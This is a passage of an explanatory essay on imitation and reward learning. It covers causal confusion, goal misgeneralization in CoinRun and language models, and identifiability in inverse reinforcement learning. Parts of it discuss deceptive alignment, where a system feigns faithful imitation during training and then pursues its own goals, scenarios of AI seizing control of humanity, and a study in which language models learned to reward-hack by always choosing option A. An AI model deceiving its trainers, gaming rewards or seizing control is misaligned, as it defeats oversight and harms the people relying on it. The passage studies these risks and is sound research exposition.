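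A "simple" policy here is smooth, depends only on the current situation, and has either no randomness or the same amount everywhere. Dropping any one of these restrictions breaks the construction. For example, a policy can use action chunking, which means committing to a short sequence of actions before taking in new readings. In a simulation of the hard system, plain behavioural cloning went badly off course. A diffusion policy, which refines random numbers into an action, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also help, and with them errors compound only to a limited extent, even under plain cloning. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

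These are worst cases, and the walking body that Foster and colleagues simulated also has continuous actions. A robot that learns to press a sponge against a door won't necessarily fail in this way, but its designer can't rule that out just because the training error is low.

### Relying on the wrong cue

A policy can also fit the recordings by relying on a spurious cue, like the blue bucket, and sometimes the cue is an effect of the action it predicts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and a dashboard with a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's braking very well. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking.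 An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out drives well.

A learner can make similar mistakes when imitating someone washing a car. When the washer rinses her sponge, water splashes on the ground next to the bucket, so the ground is wet in nearly every frame of rinsing. The learner might learn to rinse only when the ground is wet. On a dry driveway, it would never rinse the sponge and would rub the same grit into every panel.

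De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the input in standard control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the game Pong. All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. Those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well in use as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on the held-back data and the score in play. The researchers added this misleading cue deliberately, but they also cite driving results in which it arose naturally. In that work, Wang and colleagues compared a network that had access to the car's recent path with one that did not.

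| Input | Perplexity on held-back data (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the driver's behavior better but drove worse. The collision counts vary widely, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the network did worse on all three driving measures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a widespread form of causal confusion, in which a policy that sees past observations relies on the previous action.

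The wet ground accompanies the rinsing in every recording of this sort, so more of them may not help, and someone has to intervene. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of the possible cues. They then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by running the policies and measuring their reward. When they asked the expert, they needed far fewer queries than DAgger. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues change only the situation a demonstration starts from, which they tested on two small control problems. In the car example, they might hose down the driveway before the washer begins. She would still rinse only when the sponge was dirty, so the wet ground would no longer be a useful cue.

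### Is a good imitator of people safe?

The case for copying careful washers has a much larger counterpart. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

1. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
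3. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.

A system that took total control and then let humanity die out would thus be easy to tell apart from any person. A good imitator would not do this, just as a good imitator of careful washers would not use solvent. But this doesn't rule out theft, fraud or anything else that people do fairly often.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. An imitator can do well on average and still cause a rare disaster, as the example of the solvent at one step in a thousand showed, and the compounding results describe how an imitator that is good on the expert's path can become bad elsewhere. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the premise some formal support. It analyses an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do, and shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the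 demonstrator acting throughout, its probability stays bounded with the imitator acting instead. The imitator's questions quickly become rarer, but the demonstrator has to be available while it learns, which is a stronger condition than having recordings.

David Krueger had made the opposite case in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* He argued that a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations should end up approximating the process behind human decisions, which involves planning. Because the approximation will not be exact, the result might be a planner with the wrong aims, which could seek power or resources to achieve them. For instance, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the learner may reproduce the planning without the limit. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. He allowed that the approximation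 might be good enough for its mistakes to be harmless, that the human may be using information the learner lacks, and that designers could restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so the learner adopts it, and the optimal way to accomplish almost anything begins with taking control of humanity. They reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and that "people act like people, except in contexts A, B and C, where they act optimally" is a clumsy explanation. The data would also count against it, because no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense. They dispute the suggestion that a learner might land on a dangerous explanation merely because it is close to the right one, arguing that training tests each explanation on its own fit and would correct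 the difference.

This last reply comes closest to Krueger's example of the missing limit, but it works only where the limit affects behavior in the recorded situations. Suppose the washer never plans beyond the end of the afternoon. A planner without that limit might leave halfway through a wash to secure a ten-year supply of shampoo. If it would do so in the recorded situations, the loss is high and training corrects it. If its plans differ from the washer's only in situations missing from the recordings, the loss is the same with or without the limit.

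Cohen and Hutter answer five other objections, two of them from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His earlier objection is that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to, that something inside the predictor must make those decisions to improve accuracy, and that controlling humanity would help it do so. They respond that the actions of such a component have only ever affected a computation. A model of the world limited to that computation is simpler and works just as well, so the component has no reason to consider effects on anything outside it. Yudkowsky's later objection is that a system able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might contain the human kind, which is a bit lazy, but point out that working out a plan inside a simulation, such as how a thief would get into a car, does not carry it out.

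The objection Cohen and Hutter discuss at greatest length adapts work by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a component with its own goals imitates people faithfully during training so that training won't change it, then acts on its goals once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. They doubt that such a component would come to believe in a world that persists after the current prediction. They also argue that it could not protect itself. During training, its only useful contribution is to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the component. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

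The other two objections concern where a predictor might think its data comes from. Paul Christiano thinks it may be true that a predictor would give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will slip in harmful "mistakes" at a suitable moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same hypothesis without the beings is simpler. In a story by Gwern Branwen, a system comes to believe that it is a character in a tale about an AI taking over the world, and acts out the rest. But a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one would produce a plot without a working plan.

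Several of these replies rely on judgements about which explanation is simpler, and neither side has measured that in a real network. The argument also applies only to imitators. Cohen and Hutter regard systems that plan over the long term to maximise reward as a serious danger, and today's leading language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) observe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*

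### Habits, lapses and limits of skill

An imitator copies whatever the demonstrators did, including things that neither they nor the owner wanted. The log loss is lowest when the policy matches the frequencies in the data. Suppose one washer in twenty throws away the contents of the car, and the recordings give no way to predict which one will. The best-fitting policy then throws away the contents in one job out of twenty. As before, the owner values a careful hand wash at 9 and throwing away the contents at −2.5, so the average value is 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 2.5, or about 8.4.

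The engineer could instead make the policy always take the most common action, which would stop the binning. But this could also remove rare acts of care. If only one washer in twenty checks under the seats for lost earrings, the policy would never check. The change also wouldn't correct habits that everyone shares. If all the washers skip the wheel arches, the learner will too. Separating such lapses from what people actually prefer requires assumptions that the recordings don't supply.

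Skill also carries over, up to the demonstrators' level. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues holds for any expert, good or bad, because it measures how far the learner falls short of that expert. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes the related point that an imitator should mostly act as its mentor would, and treats the chance of outperforming some mentors as the main advantage of a different design. A learner trained on hand washes that reach a cleanliness of 0.9 will aim for 0.9, even if its arm is steadier than any in the recordings. The specialist from earlier would still outscore the copy 9.8 to 9, and another thousand recordings of the same hand wash would not close the gap.

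## Why the same demonstrations do not settle new tasks

The thousand recordings show family hatchbacks and vans. They don't determine how a learner that copies the washers perfectly will treat a vintage car with cracked lacquer. Two policies with the same training loss can treat this car in opposite ways.

### How a job can be new

The vintage car is a new situation. Its owner wants what the other owners wanted and the tools are the same, but a pressure washer that was safe on a hatchback would strip the vintage car's paint. A steam cleaner would be a new tool. None of the people in the demonstrations had one, so training never scored what the learner would do with one.

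The goal can be new too. Suppose the owner has found a buyer for her car and wants it cleaned for the sale. The washers in the recordings left coins, permits and drawings in the car, but this time the washer should put them in a box for her to take home. She cares about her belongings as much as before, but the same preference now requires a different action.

Sometimes a new task makes it unclear what "clean" means. Suppose a sculptor is showing a rusted wreck at an art fair and wants it clean for the opening. In the demonstrations, the washers scrubbed rust off wheel nuts and nobody minded. Here the rust is presumably part of the work, but it is unclear whether the dust on the bonnet or the moss along the sills is too. The owner of the vintage car could say at once what she wants, but the sculptor may never have thought about the moss and so may not yet have a preference that any data could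 contain.

### The rules that fit

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a car, such as whether the lacquer is cracked and whether the roof is open, and the learner has to decide for each combination of facts whether to use the pressure washer. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the recordings cover 100 of them, 924 remain, and 2⁹²⁴ different rules (a 279-digit number) agree with every recording.

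Most of these rules are absurd, but it is hard to say why. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Likewise, a thousand careful washes fit both "use a soft sponge" and "use a soft sponge until 2030 and a wire brush after that".

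Which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to state it. In English the second rule is more complicated, because it mentions a date. But Goodman added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen", and would think green the contrived colour. Goodman's solution was that people extend to new cases the terms they have a long record of extending. This may be true of people, but a machine with a different history need not share their habits.

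Saul Kripke went further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past sums can't refute this. Nor, according to the sceptic, can anything else about her, including how she would answer 68 plus 57. People are disposed to make mistakes, so a complete list of her dispositions would not show which of her answers were mistakes. The tired owner who skips the wheel arches poses the same difficulty. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, a community's shared practice allows people to call an answer correct. Philosophers dispute both the argument and whether Wittgenstein held it. For a learner, Goodman's puzzle is about which rule the evidence supports, while Kripke's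 is about whether the person was following a definite rule at all, as with the sculptor and the moss.

Real learners do not stall over any of this. They have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well. It can come from the design of the network, the training algorithm or earlier training. For a learner that reasons in probabilities, the odds between two rules r₁ and r₂ are

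p(r₁ | data) / p(r₂ | data) = [p(data | r₁) / p(data | r₂)] × [p(r₁) / p(r₂)]

If both rules predict the recordings equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and even a million recordings leave the odds unchanged. A single recording on which the rules disagree can change the odds. If r₁ gave the washer's action a probability of 0.9 and r₂ gave it 0.01, the odds would shift toward r₁ by a factor of 90.

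### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. Its standard agent did only 3.63% better than the baseline, and even that margin may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

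Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. Their formal test requires a low reward and also

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is what the agent did, p_agt is the probability of that behaviour if the agent is pursuing some goal, and p_dev is its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary policy. In a small gridworld, an agent that walked to the goal's old position came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. One that got stuck when its starting point changed scored 0.07.

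Unlike the engineer's score of 10c, the reward in CoinRun was correct on every training level. But going right always led to the coin on those levels, so the reward was the same whether an agent had learned "get the coin" or "go right". These agents learned from rewards, but recordings of a good player would be ambiguous in the same way, because she would also run right and reach the coin every time.

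One of the experiments shows how little control the designers had over which rule the agent learned. The agent had a policy and a "critic", a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Although the two components were trained together, the policy had learned just to go right.

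The bias is also hard to predict. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, either one object throughout or two in succession, then offered every agent each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. These agents tended to favour shape over colour. Both results can be right because the studies used different objects, but a designer who relied on the first would have predicted the second wrongly.

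Brown and Young also found that the agents' choices between new objects were fairly consistent. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to score the objects, and in 89.73% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The training did not reward this consistency. The agents were applying some kind of rule to cases that the training had left open.

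### Language models that always choose A

A language model may have better biases than a game-playing network, which starts with no knowledge of coins. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of the coin problem for open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A, then trained the models on them by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

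Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained on shuffled options got 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Size does not fully explain the difference, since the Llama model is slightly bigger than one of these Qwen models.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they often reached the right number but chose A anyway, so they had not simply lost the ability to do the maths. The table gives the share of test questions on which another language model, acting as judge, found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice. "Retrained" means 200 further training steps with the options shuffled.

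| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with answer always at A | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

These figures depend a good deal on the judge. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19% instead of 66% for Qwen2.5 3B, though both methods show a clear rise.

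The model also favored A on other subjects. On a small sample of 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the copy trained on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also gave the first model a single choice between honest work and something harmful, and sampled its answer 50 times. It picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was at A and never when it was at B. The model was choosing by position, regardless of what the options said, rather than showing a preference for harm.

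Language models may also bring old associations to a new task. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful kept collecting keys they had no use for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar test of a language model agent. The agent reliably reached its goal when it had to fetch a key and open a door. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and when two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. The bias was mild and did little to hurt the agent's performance, but nobody had asked for it.

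### Robots in kitchens they have not seen

Household robots are a closer comparison for the car, because they learn largely by imitation and work around people's belongings. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a two-armed robot on wheels. Its training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other types of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

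The researchers tested it in three real homes that were not in the training data, where it put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer. It succeeded consistently over ten trials per task. For a more controlled comparison, they trained versions on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so only the number of locations changed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

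This is good evidence that varied training data can prepare a robot for one kind of new situation, a new room with familiar chores. Without the data from elsewhere, performance was much worse, even for a model that had trained in the test homes. New categories of object were harder than new examples of familiar ones. The robot got better at handling both as the number of locations grew, but it improved more slowly on the new categories and relied on the web data to recognise them.

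The score in these tests was roughly the share of a task's steps that the robot completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about half the task. A robot could get full marks and still put a cast-iron pan in to soak, which some households strongly object to. Measuring preferences that differ from home to home requires a different test.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) test a successor model on more kinds of novelty. They report that it folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot remotely. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance that was new to it. Both tasks are closer to the steam cleaner than to the vintage car. However, a person could coach the robot through the air fryer task in words, and the researchers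 could then use this coaching to train a component that issues the instructions itself. So people supplied some of what the earlier demonstrations had left open. These results also come from the company's evaluations of its own model.

The same model's training addresses the case of the washer who throws away the contents of the car. The training data include failures and clumsy attempts, and human annotators have rated each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. In use, the operator asks for high quality and no mistakes. The model can therefore learn from bad examples without copying them, but the annotators decide what counts as good or bad. In the car-washing example, the ratings would account for the wheel arches only if the annotators noticed them.

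### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats many of these failures as one problem. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he uses the term *model splintering* for the breakdown of the features or concepts behind a goal, and *concept extrapolation* for extending the concept to the new circumstances. He sees a continuum of cases, from easy ones, such as whether a car is still a car after a respray, to changes in the basic picture of the world, as when relativity replaced Newton's physics and "mass" had to take on a somewhat different meaning.

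Armstrong's toy example is a system that learns from pictures of faces. The smiling faces have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad", so the expression and the word always agree, and the system has no reason to tell them apart. Then it gains the ability to change the writing. It can now produce an unsmiling face with "happy" on it, and its training labels don't determine whether that deserves a reward. A system that kept its old reward might fill its pictures with the word. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the two features no longer always agree and to work out several candidates for what the reward could have meant.

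Unlabelled data can help the learner notice that features which always coincided in training can vary separately. In another of his examples, each training picture shows one digit above another, and both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features here, but any curve in either digit would also be enough to sort the pictures. From unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1, the learner can tell that the upper and lower digits are the separate features that matter. In the same way, a car washer could learn from a photograph of the wreck that rust and neglect don't always go together, but not which of the two to act on.

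There may also be more than one good answer. Armstrong gives the example of temperature. Physics now defines it as a precise relation between energy and entropy, while another science studies how hot or cold people feel. Either could reasonably be called temperature. He does not think human values have a true essence that would settle such cases. He thinks experiment is the main way to find out whether values can be extended safely, and he cites successes such as the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

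When several extensions remain, he suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding up the logarithms of their scores. With invented numbers, the wreck might look like this:

| Action | Score if rust is dirt | Score if rust is part of the work | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the rust | 20 | 0.1 | 10.05 | 0.7 |
| Dust the bonnet | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

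Stripping the rust has the higher average score, even though it would be a disaster on one of the two readings. Dusting scores higher when logarithms are used, because they penalise very low scores heavily.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, found a case where this fails. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer. A person who has sought a high bank balance so far may always want one, or may want one only until the chain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Once the chain reaches that length, the two readings are exact opposites, and no compromise is good on both. Armstrong replied that one should ignore "grue and bleen" cases like this unless the person's behaviour or words show some sign of the flip. He also described the cautious combination as more of a placeholder than a full method.

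The reply is a sensible way to proceed, but it assumes that the learner already shares people's sense of what is relevant. Armstrong acknowledges that this sense comes from human judgement. The reply also leaves unresolved the harder cases, in which both readings are natural. If the dust is part of the sculpture too, dusting is right on one reading and vandalism on the other, and the sculptor's past behaviour may provide no evidence for either.

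### Making fewer cases new

The engineer could instead record more kinds of car. More varied training worked well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere. Variety helped less in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region in the upper right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

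Separating two features takes far fewer examples than covering every case. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations but only 45 pairs. If someone set each fact by tossing a coin, the chance that a given pair agreed in every one of 20 recordings would be less than one in a million. Real recordings separate features less efficiently because cracked lacquer, leather seats and fussy owners tend to occur together. Some facts also matter only in combination. For example, hot water is fine on a warm car but can crack a frozen windscreen.

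The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that how well training carries over to a new case depends on how far the case lies from the data and in which direction. For example, if a network has trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls within the range of the data. A fork with six tines is outside the data in one respect, and a wooden one with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is outside in several. The essay recommends varying both the features that should affect the decision, such as the number of tines, and those that shouldn't, such as the lighting, more widely. For AI systems, it would add decisions like whether to evade human control, so that developers don't have to hope that good conduct on small tasks will extend to such decisions.

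However, someone has to know what to vary. The designers of the CoinRun tests knew that the coin could be placed away from the wall. Collecting data in many real places partly removes the need for such knowledge, since a hundred homes differ in ways that nobody has listed, but the data still can't separate features that always occur together in all hundred. Black and colleagues think it infeasible to cover the plausible scenarios for a task like cleaning a kitchen just by collecting more robot data.

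Rare cases also need enough influence on training. A policy that always runs right does well on average if the coin is at the right end in all but one level in a thousand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead aims to minimise the largest regret, which is the value lost compared with the best available policy. This gives the one odd level much more weight, but only if it is among the levels the training can draw on.

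Broadening the training data works less reliably when it is done later, as a repair. After Mishra and colleagues retrained their models on shuffled options, two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Brown and Young found that goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and that a feature the agent already valued kept it from learning to value new ones. An engineer who intends to include vintage cars would do better to include them from the start.

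The essay on broadening warns that training a system to reach approved conclusions about its goals could backfire if the rest of its training pushes it toward different goals, because a capable reasoner might decide that it had been wrong about what its goals were. It also notes that little research has tested broadening directly on alignment. A more basic limit is that every added example needs a right answer. Any owner can provide one for cracked lacquer, but the engineer can't add the sculptor's wreck until someone has decided whether the moss is dirt.

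## Which preferences can be read off behaviour

A learner that only copies people washing with sponges and hoses has no example to copy when it gets a steam cleaner. But their behaviour may show what they wanted, which would help the learner use the new tool. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this by looking for a reward function that would explain what they did. A machine can then plan for that reward with its own tools, including in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

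Economists have long done something similar, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews both fields and includes an example about car taxes in Denmark. Denmark taxes new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the tax much, so past data can't show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, then calculated how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only imitated Danish drivers could not have predicted this, because no driver had faced such taxes.

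The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16–24%. Both projects assume that people choose sensibly given what they want. Even with that assumption, which makes preferences easier to infer, behaviour leaves much about them undetermined.

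### A washer who never makes mistakes

Suppose the washer always takes the best available action and the learner knows this. A reward function that gives every outcome the same number fits whatever she does, because it makes every action equally good. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no experiment can rule this function out. Someone who is indifferent to everything can act exactly like someone who cares, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some people who do care. Amin and Singh require an algorithm to be right only about people who aren't indifferent.

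Behaviour also doesn't determine the scale or zero point of a reward. The owner's utility U, a fifth of U, and U plus 100 all make the same actions optimal in every environment. Amin and Singh use the term *representational* unidentifiability for both this and the constant reward. The choice makes no practical difference, and a convention settles it, such as scoring the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. On that scale, the owner's careful hand wash scores 44/45, or about 0.98.

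*Experimental* unidentifiability is more serious, but more data of the right kind can reduce it. If the washer works on empty cars with only soap and water, a quick rinse scores 8 and a hand wash 9 under both 10c and the full reward U = 10c − 20d − 15b. Her choice of the hand wash fits both, and a thousand more washes like this one wouldn't distinguish them. If she also has solvent, using it scores 10 under 10c and −2 under U, so leaving it on the shelf shows that 10c is wrong.

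This still doesn't give the weight on damage. The true weight is 20, but if cleanliness has a weight of 10, any damage weight above about 1.7 explains why she avoids the solvent. Offering her a polishing machine that leaves the car spotless but slightly scratched would narrow the range, since with a weight of 20 she should use it only if the damage is below 0.05. If she accepts damage of 0.04 and refuses 0.06, the weight is between about 17 and 25. The weight on belongings could still be anything, because the cars were empty.

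Amin and Singh make the same point with mazes. In one, an agent takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. It may want only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that it does value y. Another maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

They also prove that very few experiments are enough if the experimenter can build any environment. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of outcomes, testing many pairs at once as in a knockout tournament, until the best and worst outcomes are known. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent switches. The owner would switch when the chance of the worst outcome is one in 45, because at those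 odds she values the gamble exactly as much as the hand wash. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes and of the precision required.

Amin and Singh consider such an all-powerful experimenter unrealistic. They also simulated one who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze with rewards from 0 to 10 on its squares. The best method that used a single maze misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5, so its estimates could hardly distinguish a large reward from none.

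### Several washers in different places

An engineer who can't build environments may be able to find people who already work in different ones. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who share a reward function but work in different conditions or differ in patience. These experts usually choose good actions but vary them somewhat. For a single expert, pick any number v(s) you like as the value of being in each situation s. There is then a reward function that makes her behaviour optimal:

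r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is how often she takes action a in situation s, T is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, γ is the weight she puts on later rewards, and λ reflects how much she varies her actions. So one expert's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every situation.

A second expert with a different T or γ gives another formula for the same reward. Setting the two formulas equal produces linear equations with two unknowns per situation. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is determined, up to a constant, exactly when these equations have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of situations, leaving only one number free. The test uses only the environments and the experts' patience, so an engineer who knows these can apply it before recording anyone.

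Some common situations fail the test however many experts there are. Someone washing a car can't affect the weather, so a person who enjoys rain for its own sake and a person who hates it would wash the car in the same way if their other preferences matched. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine can't affect the weather either. But if the machine can control something that no washer could, the recordings don't show how it should do so.

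Rolland and colleagues also show that identifying the reward is easier if it must be a weighted sum of a few chosen features, as U is, but the engineer then has to choose the right features. A learner limited to cleanliness, damage and belongings can find good weights for all three without learning that the owner minds a thousand-pound bill.

### What unlimited data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what stays ambiguous about a reward function when a learner has unlimited data from one environment. One case is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, like Alice in the vase experiments, who takes better actions with higher probability. Her behaviour determines her reward function, except for two kinds of change to it that would leave her behaviour the same.

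The first, *potential shaping*, adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. A learner might wrongly conclude that the washer gains a reward when a car gets soapy and loses it when she rinses the car. This error is harmless because potential shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment.

The second can do real damage. The washer has to choose an action before she knows how it will turn out, so her choices depend only on its average value. Suppose a pressure washer scratches one car in ten. In this invented example, two reward functions give it the same average value:

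| Reward function | No scratch | Scratch | Average if 10% scratch | Average if 90% scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The washer's | 1 | −5 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| The learner's | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The learner's reward function treats scratches as good, yet it explains everything the car washer does. If the garage then takes on cars with softer lacquer, nine in ten of which the pressure washer would scratch, the learner will use it on all of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the learned reward can give that action any average value. The proof requires a reward function that can value the same result differently depending on the action that led to it. If the learner assumes that a scratch has the same value however it happens, the car washer's choices between methods with different risks can expose the mistake.

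These ambiguities do no harm in the original environment, because every reward function that fits the data leads to a policy that is also best for the true one. But an engineer who only wanted the car washed under the old conditions could have used imitation. The reason to infer a reward was to handle new conditions, where the guarantees are weakest. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, as Amin and Singh do.

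Mistakes can make behaviour more informative. If someone comparing pieces of behaviour gets close comparisons wrong more often than easy ones, how often she prefers one to the other shows how much better it is, whereas perfect comparisons show only the order. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever she wants, so her move reveals nothing about her preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows which reward she prefers. In both cases, the learner has to know what kind of mistakes the person makes.

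### A washer who does make mistakes

If a tired owner washing her car skips the wheel arches, a learner that assumes she never errs will infer that she doesn't want them clean. A learner can allow for mistakes by modelling her as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes her skill, forgetfulness, tiredness and false beliefs. The learner observes the policy p(R) and has to infer R.

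*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that the policy alone does not restrict the reward function R, because for any R, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always does what the person did.

Reversing both parts gives the most worrying alternative. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were flipped, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

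(−p)(−R) = p(R)

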